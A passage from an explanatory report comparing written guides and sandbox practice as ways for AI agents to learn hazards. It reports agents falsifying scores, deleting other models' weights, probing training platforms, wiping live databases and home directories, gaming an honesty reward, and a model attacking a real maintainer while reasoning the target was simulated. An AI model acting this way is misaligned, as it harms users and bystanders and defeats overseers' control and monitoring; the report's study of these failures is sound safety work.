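Their first result is discouraging. In the worst case, an agent whose requests for help become rare is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor could always avoid one. To do better, the agent needs a mentor whose choices follow a learnable pattern, and an environment in which advice for one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If $\pi^m(x)$ is the mentor's action in situation $x$, the second condition is

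$$\big|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

The left side is the difference in safety between the right advice for $x$ and advice borrowed from another situation $x'$. It is at most a constant $L$ times the distance between the two situations. The agent acts alone when its situation is close to one where the mentor chose the action it is considering. Otherwise it asks the mentor. Under these conditions, the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks both shrink towards zero as runs get longer. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the result to agents that must also earn a high reward, without resets or prior knowledge.

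How often such an agent asks for help depends on how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. With $n$ numbers, the 2025 paper's upper bound for avoiding catastrophe is about $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ requests over $T$ steps, ignoring constant factors. Over a million steps, that is about 32,000 requests if one number is enough and about 530,000 if it takes ten. These are worst-case figures, and a real agent might ask less. But a database migration would take more than ten numbers to describe, which raises the bound.

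The agent also has to judge which situations are similar. If its measure of similarity gives little weight to a database's address, it will mistake the live database for a familiar test copy and reset it without asking. Plaut and colleagues answer that a good description of the two situations would place them far apart, and that the agent only has to notice when a situation is new. They acknowledge that even this is far from trivial.

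### What a reset changes

In a sandbox, the agent can press the left button and see what happens. If the records disappear, someone reloads them, and the agent now knows which button to press on the live system. That observation is as useful to the agent as the true sentence in the manual.

An agent can learn about a hazard in a sandbox only if the sandbox reproduces it. Suppose the agent must choose between two buttons, one of which erases data. If the sandbox contains no data to erase, both buttons look harmless and the agent has only an even chance of choosing the safe one. If the dangerous button also finishes the job faster, the agent will learn to prefer it.

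Singh and colleagues treat coverage (which events the tests included) and containment (how much harm the tests could do) as separate assumptions. A test database with no network connection is well contained, but an agent can't learn from it what happens when a settings file points to the wrong server. For any claim $D$ about how a system will behave after deployment, they propose a weakest-link rule:

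$$\mathcal{L}(D) = \min_{d \in \text{Rel}(D)} e(d)$$

Here $\text{Rel}(D)$ is the set of things the claim depends on, and $e(d)$ is the strength of the evidence for each, from absent to strong. One of the paper's worked examples is an agent that completes most of its tasks in simulated websites and tools. The records of its runs may be excellent, but if nobody has tested whether permission checks would contain it on real accounts, the claim that it is safe to use there has no support, however many simulated tasks it completes.

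Plaut and colleagues object more broadly to relying on resets, arguing that a sufficiently general agent will inevitably meet real-world situations that its training didn't include. Cohen and colleagues compare the problem to raising children. Parents try to arrange a child's surroundings so that the child can recover from any mistake: "Breaking an arm is fine; breaking a neck is not." By the time the parents step back, the child should be able to judge which unknown things are too dangerous to try. On this view, a good sandbox should teach an agent both which commands to avoid and when to stop and ask.

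### Safe during training or safe afterwards

When an environment can be reset, developers can ignore how an agent behaves while it is learning. Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) note in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* that researchers have mostly cared about the policy at the end of training, and that many standard methods assume the agent tries every action in every state repeatedly. That may be reasonable in a virtual environment, but a robot that learns while working near people has to be safe during training too.

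Their own method is for such cases. The agent can recognise dangerous states nearby but doesn't know exactly where its actions lead. It counts where each action has taken it so far and uses the counts to estimate the risk of entering a dangerous state within the next few steps. It also works out how uncertain that estimate is, with the help of Cantelli's inequality. In its standard form, this is

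$$P(\rho \ge \bar{\rho} + \lambda) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \lambda^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the true risk, $\bar{\rho}$ is the estimate, $\sigma$ is its standard deviation and $\lambda$ is the margin below the limit. Suppose that the estimated risk is 5% and the limit is 15%. If the standard deviation is 1 percentage point, the chance that the true risk reaches the limit is at most 1%. If it is 5 points, the chance could be as high as 20%, and a cautious agent should choose something else.

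The argument about the two buttons still applies to this method. The agent has to recognise a dangerous state before entering it, so someone has already told it what danger looks like or programmed its sensors to detect it.

An agent can be safe during training but not afterwards, or the other way round. An agent that wipes a thousand test copies of a database may have learned never to wipe a live one. If engineers block every dangerous command during training, the agent does no harm while it learns, but it may never learn to avoid those commands and may run them once someone removes the block.

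### When practice does damage

An agent can repeat the same mistake many times during training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, warns that an agent practising on a live website could carry out an irreversible action "ten thousand times at 3 a.m." It recommends training only on copies or mock systems, and requiring human confirmation for risky actions once the agent is in use.

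A model can also do damage from inside a training system. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Half*, trained eight small open models by reinforcement learning on ordinary programming problems. They added a system prompt that gave the model a reason to misbehave. For example, it might mention that a file records the model's scores and that developers may abandon the model if it does badly. The researchers then checked whether the model's programs also did something harmful, such as falsifying scores, deleting another model's weights or using up the machine's memory. These are the shares of scenarios in which this happened at least once during training:

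| Model | Prompt asks for the harm | Prompt hints at it | Prompt gives only background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 85.6% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 91.7% | 49.4% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3% | 33.3% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning first | 20.8% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning first | 48.3% | 15.8% | 3.3% |

The reasoning models were protected because they mostly ignored the system prompt and focused on the programming problem. They lost that protection when they worked as agents and found the same text in a file next to the problem. With background information alone, the figure rose from 5.8% to 69.2% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 3.3% to 84.2% for the smaller one.

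These figures overstate the danger in ordinary training. The scenarios were written to tempt the models, and a training run counted if it produced even one harmful program. Zhang and colleagues expect such behaviour to be sporadic under current practice. The models were also responding to a motive in the text, which isn't exploration in the usual sense.

In a longer run where the prompt told Llama to leak data, rewarding only correct solutions soon reduced leaks to a low level, because programs that leaked data usually failed to solve the problem. Adding a reward for following instructions made leaks more common again. A more capable model might write programs that both solve the problem and leak data, so rewarding correct solutions would no longer discourage leaks.

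A sandbox limits this kind of damage but doesn't eliminate it. Zhang and colleagues note that a program inside the sandbox can still slow down or crash the training run. Some sandboxes allow network access by default, developers sometimes loosen restrictions so that an agent can use its tools, and several public training systems have no sandbox at all.

Reports from large training systems describe similar problems. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), which covers the sandboxes of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes agents that crashed the systems they were running on, which can disrupt other tasks on the same machines. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes an agent that took unauthorised actions outside its intended boundary during training, although no prompt had asked for them. The first sign came from security monitoring, not from training metrics. Agents have also harmed outsiders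 during testing. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that OpenAI's models broke out of a security test in July 2026 and attacked a real company.

*Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that agents in training probed the platform itself in 25 environments. The probes it lists ended only the agents' own sessions, and the developers found no case of an agent obtaining credentials. But a crash can also corrupt what an agent learns. If the environment gives a crashed session a score of zero, training treats the zero as a real failure, and the agent may learn to avoid a safe action.

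Resetting the sandbox doesn't undo what the agent has learned, which is stored in the model's weights, so developers also need saved copies of the model. According to *CheatBench* (2026), Anthropic rolled back a training run after its agents had learned, among other things, to earn an honesty reward by adding excessive disclaimers.

Making a sandbox cover more hazards can weaken its containment. Singh and colleagues warn that connecting a sandbox to production software can give an agent a route out, even if everything the agent is supposed to act on is simulated. To learn about the danger of connecting to the wrong server, the migrating agent needs a server that looks live. The company could safely use a decoy with its own password, in a sandbox with no route to the real server. Connecting the real server instead would make practice as dangerous as the job.

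## Do lessons from a sandbox hold when the consequences are real?

Practice with a decoy server helps the migrating agent only if the agent then treats the real server the same way. The sim-to-real gap, a term from robotics, covers the differences between a sandbox and the real environment that stop lessons from carrying over. For the migrating agent, the gap has four parts:

| What differs | In the sandbox | On the live system |
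|---|---|---|
| How things work | A backup takes a second | A backup takes two hours, and the agent gives up waiting |
| How people behave | A simulated colleague answers every question fully | The real colleague replies "just get it done" |
| Which hazards exist | Every settings file points to the test copy | One old file points to the live database |
| What the agent thinks is at stake | Nothing, and the agent is right | The agent still thinks nothing is at stake |

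Developers can make a sandbox's mechanics, simulated people and hazards more realistic, but the agent's belief about the stakes is harder to fix. An agent that correctly learns that nothing is at stake in the sandbox may keep assuming this outside it.

### Simulated networks

In *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026) examine the gap between the sandbox and real use for agents that defend computer networks against intruders. A company can't let such an agent learn from its mistakes on a working network, so the agent trains on a simulated one, with simulated attackers and employees.

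The gap between a sandbox and a real network can be split in two. The virtualisation gap is the difference between the simulated network and the real one, including the people on it. The modelling gap appears when developers turn the network into a learning problem and decide what the agent sees, what it can do, how time passes and what earns a reward. Training on the real network would close the virtualisation gap but not the modelling gap.

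Simplified simulators often contain artefacts, patterns that exist only in the simulator. An agent that relies on one may do very well in training but behave unpredictably on a real network. For example, if the migrating agent's sandbox always lists the live database second, the agent may learn to be careful with whatever comes second. The simulated people matter as much. If the attackers are too predictable, the agent learns a brittle defence. If there are no ordinary users, it may learn to keep intruders out by cutting everyone off.

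The rewards show how an accurate simulation can still teach the wrong lesson. Hicks and colleagues give a typical set: −2 when an intruder has compromised a machine, −1 for restoring a machine and +0.1 for leaving things alone. Suppose the −2 applies at every step and the agent expects an intruder to stay for ten steps. If $p$ is the chance that a machine is compromised, restoring it pays when

$$20p > 1 + 0.1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > 5.5\%$$

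So the agent should interrupt an employee's work when it sees a 6% chance that something is wrong. That threshold may be sensible for a receptionist's computer but disastrous for a hospital's, and making the sandbox's network traffic more realistic wouldn't reveal the mistake.

Simulator designers also choose how to model time. A simulator usually waits while the agent thinks, but a real network keeps running. If the migrating agent takes a backup, spends ten minutes planning and then resets the database, it loses every order customers placed in those ten minutes. The same steps are safe on a test copy with no customers.

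This framework came out of a workshop with 25 specialists. It is a good list of what to check, but it is based on their experience, not on measurements of how trained agents performed on real networks.

### Simulated customers

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between simulated and real people in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. τ-bench, the customer-service test, uses a language model as the customer. The researchers replaced that model with 451 people, who acted out 165 of the benchmark's tasks. Three separate groups covered every task. The researchers kept GPT-5.2 as the agent and compared the people with 31 simulated customers.

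The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. It did better with most of the general-purpose models playing the customer than it did with people, which Zhou and colleagues call an "easy mode". Simulated customers tend to give all their details at once, stay polite and quietly try something else when the agent makes a mistake. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of messages were polite, compared with 15% from people, and 1% were short, compared with 29% from people.

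The researchers combined six measures into an index from 0 to 100. Four covered behaviour, one covered how closely the agent's success rates matched those with human customers, and one covered how customers rated the service. The best simulator scored 76.0, while the human groups scored 92.7 when compared with each other. A simulator can be accurate on one measure and poor on another. With GPT-4o as the simulator, the agent's success rates, compared across tasks of similar difficulty, differed from those with humans by 9.6 percentage points on average, hardly more than the 8.1 points between human groups, but GPT-4o's style of communication was among the least human.

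Trying to fix this by telling the simulator how people behave had mixed results in a trial on 50 tasks. A prompt based on these findings made some of GPT-5-mini's habits more human but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6.

People also disagreed with the benchmark's automatic score. They judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the runs scored as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those scored as passes. An agent trained on that score therefore learns something different from what customers want.

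None of this work measured harm, and the participants were also playing roles, with no money or bookings of their own at stake. But the differences suggest a problem for learning about hazards. If a simulated colleague volunteers that "this is the live database", the agent doesn't need to check. A simulated colleague who never loses patience gives the agent no practice at resisting pressure, and in Alt's robot tests several models gave in when an operator pressed them to continue. The same concern applies to the simulated user in OpenAI's Codex training if real colleagues edit files in less obvious ways.

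### Real people in an exercise

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well models could solve hacking exercises. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and tried to attack a real person who maintained a software project and had no connection to the test. In its reasoning, the model called the people it was targeting "personas" and treated them as part of the exercise.

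Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tried to find out whether better information would have stopped it. Agents on long tasks periodically replace the record of their work with a summary, which let the researchers change what the model knew:

1. They took the summary from just before a key moment in the attack and removed misleading words such as "persona" and "sim".
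2. They added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise, or that the model was on the real internet.
3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with 25 runs at each of nine levels of clarification. A simulator without internet access invented the results of its actions, so the reruns could harm nobody.
4. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked whether continuing would harm a real person and whether it was within the rules.

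With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers added a section to the summary with an explicit instruction not to attack, the model still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

Sixteen statements about the situation changed the model's answers but not its actions, while a single prohibition stopped it in 22 runs. That is encouraging for written rules, but with so few runs the true rate of disobedience could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that a company would normally put such a rule in its instructions rather than in a summary, where the model might give it less weight.

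Six of the seven models in the main comparison (Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) often continued after saying, when asked, that they would be harming real people. Only Claude Opus 5.5 never continued. "Continuing" includes preparing an attack as well as attempting one. The result also depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch between words and actions in just three models.

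This resembles the gap that Tang and colleagues found between judging a risk and avoiding it, but here the models also produced reasons for ignoring the risk. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57% of the runs that continued contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Such reasoning often came with a claim that the people or the setting was simulated.

### Evidence that points one way

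Järviniemi and colleagues collected 15 invalid arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common one was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which the models took as a sign of a planted target. Many real programmers keep such a file. Bayes' rule shows why the argument fails:

$$\frac{P(\text{simulated} \mid e)}{P(\text{real} \mid e)} = \frac{P(\text{simulated})}{P(\text{real})} \times \frac{P(e \mid \text{simulated})}{P(e \mid \text{real})}$$

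Here $e$ is the file. If a real project is as likely to contain it as a simulated one, the last fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Mythos 5 sometimes even counted a clock showing 2026, the correct year, as evidence of a simulation.

All of Mythos 5's invalid arguments supported the conclusion that let it continue. It also used more of them than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability doesn't explain the pattern. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that helped finish tasks, though they had little information about the training.

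Anthropic found similar reasoning when it assessed four other incidents, in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the exercises, so the documentation was wrong and the containment failed. In July, Anthropic had described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. After further tests, it concluded that the models' reasoning was biased. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when they saw individual results from the incident without the preceding work.

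The incidents also show that agents can go wrong in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack because the company had the same name as the fictional target. Adding clues that nobody had authorised the attack made the model much less likely to proceed. An internal research model built up a theory that it was on a replica of the whole internet. It stopped as soon as it realised the theory was false, but carried on in most reruns from points in that transcript.

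An agent trained mostly in sandboxes has some reason to expect that its next task will be in one too. During training, the belief that "this is only an exercise" is nearly always true and does no harm. It is uncertain whether this explains the bias. Anthropic found biased reasoning in some of its training runs, but the problem did not become more frequent as training went on, and adding training environments aimed at good conduct reduced it.

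### What a simulated rerun can establish

The reruns have the same weakness as any sandbox. The claim that the maintainer was simulated was true in the reruns, though it had been false in the incident, so a model that recognized the simulation could continue without risking harm to anyone. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore left GPT-6 Astra out of the main comparison.

They also built a larger test with 100 invented scenarios, each with a hacking exercise and a tempting target outside its limits. The table shows how often models reached the last stage of an attack on that target, and how often they stated in their reasoning that the results of their actions were fabricated:

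| Model | Reached the last stage | Stated that results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

GPT-6 Astra's 32% may overstate what it would do on the real internet. The low figures for newer Claude models may understate what they would do, because those models more often suspected that their conduct was being tested and may have behaved well for that reason. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2% of runs. A score of zero is also less reassuring when a model held back for practical reasons. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 mostly stopped because they expected the attack to fail, while Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned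 that it was harmful or out of bounds.

Still, models also claim to be in a simulation during real use, so the claim is not a good reason to dismiss bad behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that this happens in 0.76% of its internal traffic. In July, Mythos 5 made the claim about a real person.

### Taking a live system for a test one

Agents make a similar mistake in ordinary work, where nobody has told them they are in an exercise. The clearest case is PocketOS, the rental-management company whose live database an agent deleted. According to eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After 'Guessing Instead Of Verifying'*, the agent was working in staging, the company's rehearsal environment, when its credentials didn't match. It looked for a workaround and found an access token in an unrelated file. The company had created the token for routine work and did not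 realise it also gave access to the live system.

A sandbox would have included this hazard only if its builders had known about the token, and in that case they could simply have restricted the token.

In the other case, GPT-5.6 deleted users' home directories. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's engineering lead for Codex, who explained that the model tried to point the setting that names the home directory at a temporary folder, then deleted the real directory by mistake. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* describes one such loss. During a clean-up on the investor Matt Shumer's computer, a second agent reviewing the work reportedly expanded the setting incorrectly and began deleting his home directory. He stopped it after it had removed most of his files.

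In a sandbox, an agent that confuses the home directory with the temporary folder may still finish its task and earn the full reward, because the home directory is usually just as disposable. This makes the mistake easy to miss.

How sure should an agent be that it is on a test system? In the earlier invented example, a reset finishes a failed migration for a reward of 1, while careful repair is worth 0.9. If $q$ is the chance that the connection is live and a wiped live database costs 100 points, the reset is worthwhile only if

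$$1 - 100q > 0.9 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q < 0.001$$

The agent should be more than 99.9% sure that it has a test copy. Starting the job in staging doesn't justify that much confidence, but reading the connection's address might.

### Laboratory scores and field reports

Laboratory tests suggest that agents have become much less destructive. On a test of destructive actions in production systems, the failure rate was 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, according to the summary of Anthropic's Mythos Preview system card in hugobowne's *Reckless Agentic Behavior*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the model takes significantly fewer reckless and destructive actions than its two predecessors.

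Even with these results, Anthropic urged customers not to use Mythos Preview where reckless actions could do damage that is hard to reverse, according to hugobowne in *Claude Code*. Milder cases of recklessness appeared during internal use of Opus 4.8 despite the better scores. Anthropic admits that its pre-release tests of the later Mythos 5 did not reveal misconduct as serious as the incidents. It had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution.

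OpenAI tests whether a model avoids overwriting a user's changes by deliberately putting conflicting changes in the agent's way. GPT-5.6 Sol failed this test about one time in six, and the two smaller GPT-5.6 models scored lower, at 0.81 and 0.73. Most real sessions contain no such conflicts, which explains why OpenAI describes the file deletions users reported as a handful of cases. The score is useful for comparing models but doesn't estimate how often users will lose data.

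Since the test covers only conflicting edits, even a perfect score would have been compatible with the loss of the home directories.

Field reports have their own weaknesses. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) records losses that developers described in public, but nobody knows how many other losses went unreported or how many sessions went well. Vaughan's *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026) describes a developer who lost a live database when GPT-5.6 Sol ran "destructive integration tests" without being asked. Vaughan argues that every reported deletion happened with full access and no sandbox.

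That is good evidence that containment limits the damage, but poor evidence about the model's behaviour. An attempted deletion that a sandbox blocks does the user no harm and is unlikely to be reported in the news, so the model may have attempted deletions just as often in both settings.

Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* quotes OpenAI's plans to update the model's standing instructions, steer users towards safer permissions and add safeguards to the harness. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting data without needing extra written cautions, but after the deletions it turned to written instructions again.

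Two laboratory tests can rank the same models differently. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions in realistic browsing and office tasks. But in the 100 hacking scenarios, Astra reached the last stage of an attack more than four times as often as Sol. Both findings may be right, because the hazards were different and Astra usually stated that its results were fake. A company could not decide from either test alone which model to trust with its database.

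### Matched tests

To find out whether a lesson carries over, someone has to measure the same behaviour in the sandbox and in real use. OpenAI came close to this with its "deployment simulation", which OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes:

1. OpenAI takes the opening parts of real coding sessions by its own staff.
2. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each continue from the same points. Another model simulates the results of their tool calls, using a copy of the code and records of earlier calls.
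3. A monitor rates what each model does for misconduct, from 0 to 4. Level 3 is something a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.
4. OpenAI compares the predicted change between the models with the change it sees when it monitors real internal use.

The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would reach level 3 more often than GPT-5.5, and the increase in real use was similar in size, though the absolute rates stayed low. In one real case, a user authorised an agent to delete three virtual machines. The agent couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking and may have destroyed unsaved work on one of them.

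This is the best evidence here that a simulation can predict how models behave when the consequences are real. It probably worked because the sessions began with real requests and real code. When GPT-5.6 Sol was asked to pick the real continuation from pairs of real and simulated ones, it chose the simulated one 42% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The models also rarely mentioned that they might be in a test. A separate simulation of ordinary ChatGPT conversations was less accurate, and its estimate for a typical kind of misconduct differed from the rate in real use by a factor of 1.5.

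There are two reasons for caution. First, the monitor relies on the model's written reasoning in the simulation and in real use, so it could make the same mistake in both. Anthropic found that its monitors of this kind would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the target as simulated. Second, OpenAI compared two different models. That shows a simulation can forecast a difference between models, but not that a lesson from sandbox training holds in real use.

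To test a lesson, a developer would need two versions of one model, with and without the sandbox training. Let $s_0$ and $s_1$ be the rates of dangerous actions in the sandbox before and after training, and $f_0$ and $f_1$ the rates in monitored real use. One simple measure of transfer is

$$T = \frac{1 - f_1/f_0}{1 - s_1/s_0}$$

$T$ is the proportional improvement in real use divided by the proportional improvement in the sandbox. Suppose training cuts the rate of unchecked resets from 10% to 1% in the sandbox, and from 4 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 on real systems. Then $T = 0.5/0.9$, or about 0.56, so a little over half of the proportional improvement carried over.

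The developer needs about 100 sandbox runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting these improvements at the usual standard of significance, but about 118,000 real runs of each. A large AI company has that much traffic, but a single company migrating its databases doesn't.

A company can study how an agent behaves in real use without suffering real losses. If the agent's credentials can't delete live data, the company can count the deletions that the agent attempts and the system refuses. It can also count warning signs that are more common than disasters, such as the agent issuing a reset command without first reading the connection's address. For agents that deal with customers, Zhou and colleagues suggest testing widely with simulators and then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, to see whether the ranking of agents stays the same.

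The developer should also check whether the agent can tell the sandbox from real use. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 very consistently rated records of real internal use as more realistic than test records, except for one narrow group of sandbox tests. If an agent can tell the difference while it works, it may be careful in the sandbox because it expects a test, or careless there because it thinks nothing can go wrong. The developer can get some idea of the size of this effect by comparing runs in which the agent mentions a test or simulation with runs in which it doesn't, though an agent may suspect a test without saying so.

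## Which source works better, and how can the two be combined?

An ideal experiment would give one agent a manual, let another practise in a sandbox, and count how often each caused harm. The closest published comparisons instead count how many tasks agents finish with guides written by people and with guides that agents wrote for themselves.

### Guides by people and guides by agents

Developers call these guides "skills". Each is a folder of written instructions that an agent can open during a task, sometimes with scripts and worked examples. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, tested them on 87 professional tasks, such as estimating flood risk from river data, with a program to check each result. Agents attempted the tasks without guides and then with guides that experts had prepared. Three agents also wrote their own guides and worked from those alone. These are the shares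 of tasks they passed:

| Agent | No guide | Own guide | Expert guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Expert guides raised success by 18.2 to 24.8 points, and the agents' own guides lowered it by 8.1 to 11.5.

This result is weak evidence against learning by trial, because the agents had hardly tried anything when they wrote. Their prompt let them read the task and inspect the environment, but told them "Do not solve the task directly." A fresh copy of the agent attempted the task afterwards. The result mostly shows that an agent gains nothing by writing down what it already believes. Zhang and colleagues found the same thing when they trained agents on explanations written without observed results.

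Bad content also explains only part of the loss. In 10 of 12 audited runs with Codex and Gemini, the solving agent never opened or mentioned the guide. In another case, writing the guide used up the run. But one guide that an agent did use listed as a "critical gotcha" that a scan's measurements were in millimetres, and both runs that relied on it submitted a mass wrong by a factor of 1,000. The expert guide warned against that assumption, though the benchmark's maintainers later accepted the millimetre reading too, which makes the case less clear. A note that identified the wrong server as the test copy, without any caveat, would be worse than no note.

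An earlier version of SkillsBench gave a milder result. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that expert guides raised success by 16.2 points in that version, while self-written ones lowered it by 1.3. The benefit of expert guides is about the same in the current version, averaging 16.6 points across its 18 agents. The harm from self-written guides seems to depend much more on the set-up.

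In *MUSE-Autoskill* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026), the agent first attempted each task without a guide. It turned a usable run into a guide, tested the guide before saving it, and then attempted the same task five more times. On the 47 tasks for which it made a guide, it scored 85.2%, compared with 81.2% with human-written guides and 74.9% with no guide.

Across all 75 tasks, the agent scored higher with human guides (59.7%) than with its own (53.4%), because tasks without a self-made guide counted as zero. This rule barely lowered its score, because the agent had scored nothing on those 28 tasks without guides: its total on the other 47 equals its total on all 75. Human guides raised its score on the 28 to about 24%. The agent could write a good guide after succeeding at a task, but on the hardest tasks it had no success to learn from and needed someone else's knowledge.

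The 85.2% is also inflated because the agent practised on the test tasks, while SkillsBench bars human guides from containing answers to particular tasks. On a second benchmark, SkillLearnBench, the agent scored 43% with no guide, 48% with its own and 72% with human ones.

Bek, Bok and Sun (2026) ran a similar comparison in *FinSkillBench* on investment tasks, such as building a portfolio or checking whether one breaks a client's limits. Agents scored an average of 0.366 with no guide, 0.371 with a guide they wrote themselves and 0.528 with a human-written guide, excluding one model that failed every task. The gain of 0.005 from self-written guides could easily be chance. Here too, the agent wrote its guide before answering, within the same run, so it had no finished attempt to learn from. The human guides came with working calculation programs that the agents without guides lacked, so the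 written instructions probably explain only part of the larger gain.

Guides that models wrote from long source material didn't reliably help an agent in one study. *Skill Generation Pipelines for LLM Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested guides written from code repositories and long documents, using the same agent throughout. Without a guide, the agent passed 13.8% of the code tasks and 23.4% of the document tasks. With guides, its average pass rate was 10.8 to 14.4% on the code tasks and 21.4 to 25.0% on the document tasks, depending on which of five methods produced them.

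These results may mean that a guide helps when someone has checked whether its contents are true. The experts had done this through their own work, and Lin's agent had done it by trying. The studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

### Finished tasks and avoided harm

None of these comparisons measured harm. An agent that finishes more migrations with an expert guide might also wipe more databases. *Skill Coverage* (2026) notes that an agent may complete a task while using only some of the behaviours its guide describes. *SkillForgeBench* (2026), which checks the procedure as well as the result, found that weaker agents routinely drop the procedure just to produce a deliverable.

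*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an agent's success and its safety can differ. It studies lost acknowledgements, in which a remote system carries out a request but its reply never arrives. The agent sees an error and sends the request again. If the request was a payment, the customer pays twice.

The researchers ran each task twice from the same random seed, once normally and once with the reply cut off. If $C_i$ is 1 when the agent succeeds in the normal run of pair $i$, and $F_i$ is 1 when it succeeds in the faulty run, their recovery score is

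$$\text{CRSR} = \frac{\sum_i C_i F_i}{\sum_i C_i}$$

Two small Llama models succeeded in 83.5% of normal runs but recovered in only 46.7% of the corresponding faulty runs. The recovery rate counts only tasks that the agent can do when nothing goes wrong. When the software simply retried after an error, 53.3% of trials produced a duplicate effect, such as a second charge.

The standard engineering remedy is to attach a unique key to each request so that the server can ignore a repeat. Adding keys raised recovery from 40% to 100% for subscription renewals and from 65% to 100% for wire transfers. The keys had no effect on six of the 12 workflows, where the server didn't protect against repeats. In a database migration, the database itself prevented the same change from being applied twice.

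Reading and trial both help with this hazard. An agent can learn about keys from any good manual, but a manual can easily be wrong about whether a particular server honours them, and that is easy to test. An ordinary sandbox, where every reply arrives, would reveal neither the hazard nor the remedy, so somebody has to know about lost replies and build them in.

### Read, predict, test, write, check

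The two sources can be combined so that reading tells the agent what to try and trial tells it whether the manual was right. Take the planning tool that Madden describes. The procedure for the migrating agent would be:

1. **Read the mechanics.** The agent reads that the planning command empties the scratch database, and that a field in the settings file says which database that is.
2. **Predict the hazard.** It reasons that if the field holds the address of a database with real records, planning will erase them. It writes down what it expects to see before it runs anything.
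3. **Test the prediction in the sandbox.** An engineer provides two test databases with invented records and no route to the live system. The agent puts the second one's address in the field and runs the command, and a separate program counts the records before and after.
4. **Write the finding down.** The note gives the command, the version tested, the condition and the result, along with what to do instead: compare the address in the field with the live one before planning.
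5. **Have a person check the note.** The database administrator confirms that it fits the company's systems and covers neither too much nor too little, and adds what the sandbox couldn't show, such as which addresses are live.

An agent that skips the first two steps might run thousands of migrations without ever putting a wrong address in that field. If it skips the third, it has to depend on a manual that may be out of date, or on its own untested reasoning, which did badly in SkillsBench.

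If no records disappear in the test, either the prediction was wrong or the sandbox couldn't show the harm. The engineer can tell these apart by deleting a few records on purpose and checking that the counter registers the loss.

*Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested the middle part of this procedure. An agent first explores an environment without a task and summarises what it found, including constraints and failed actions. An agent then attempts a task with that summary in its prompt. The researchers measured how thorough the exploration was by listing things worth discovering in each environment and calculating the share that the agent found.

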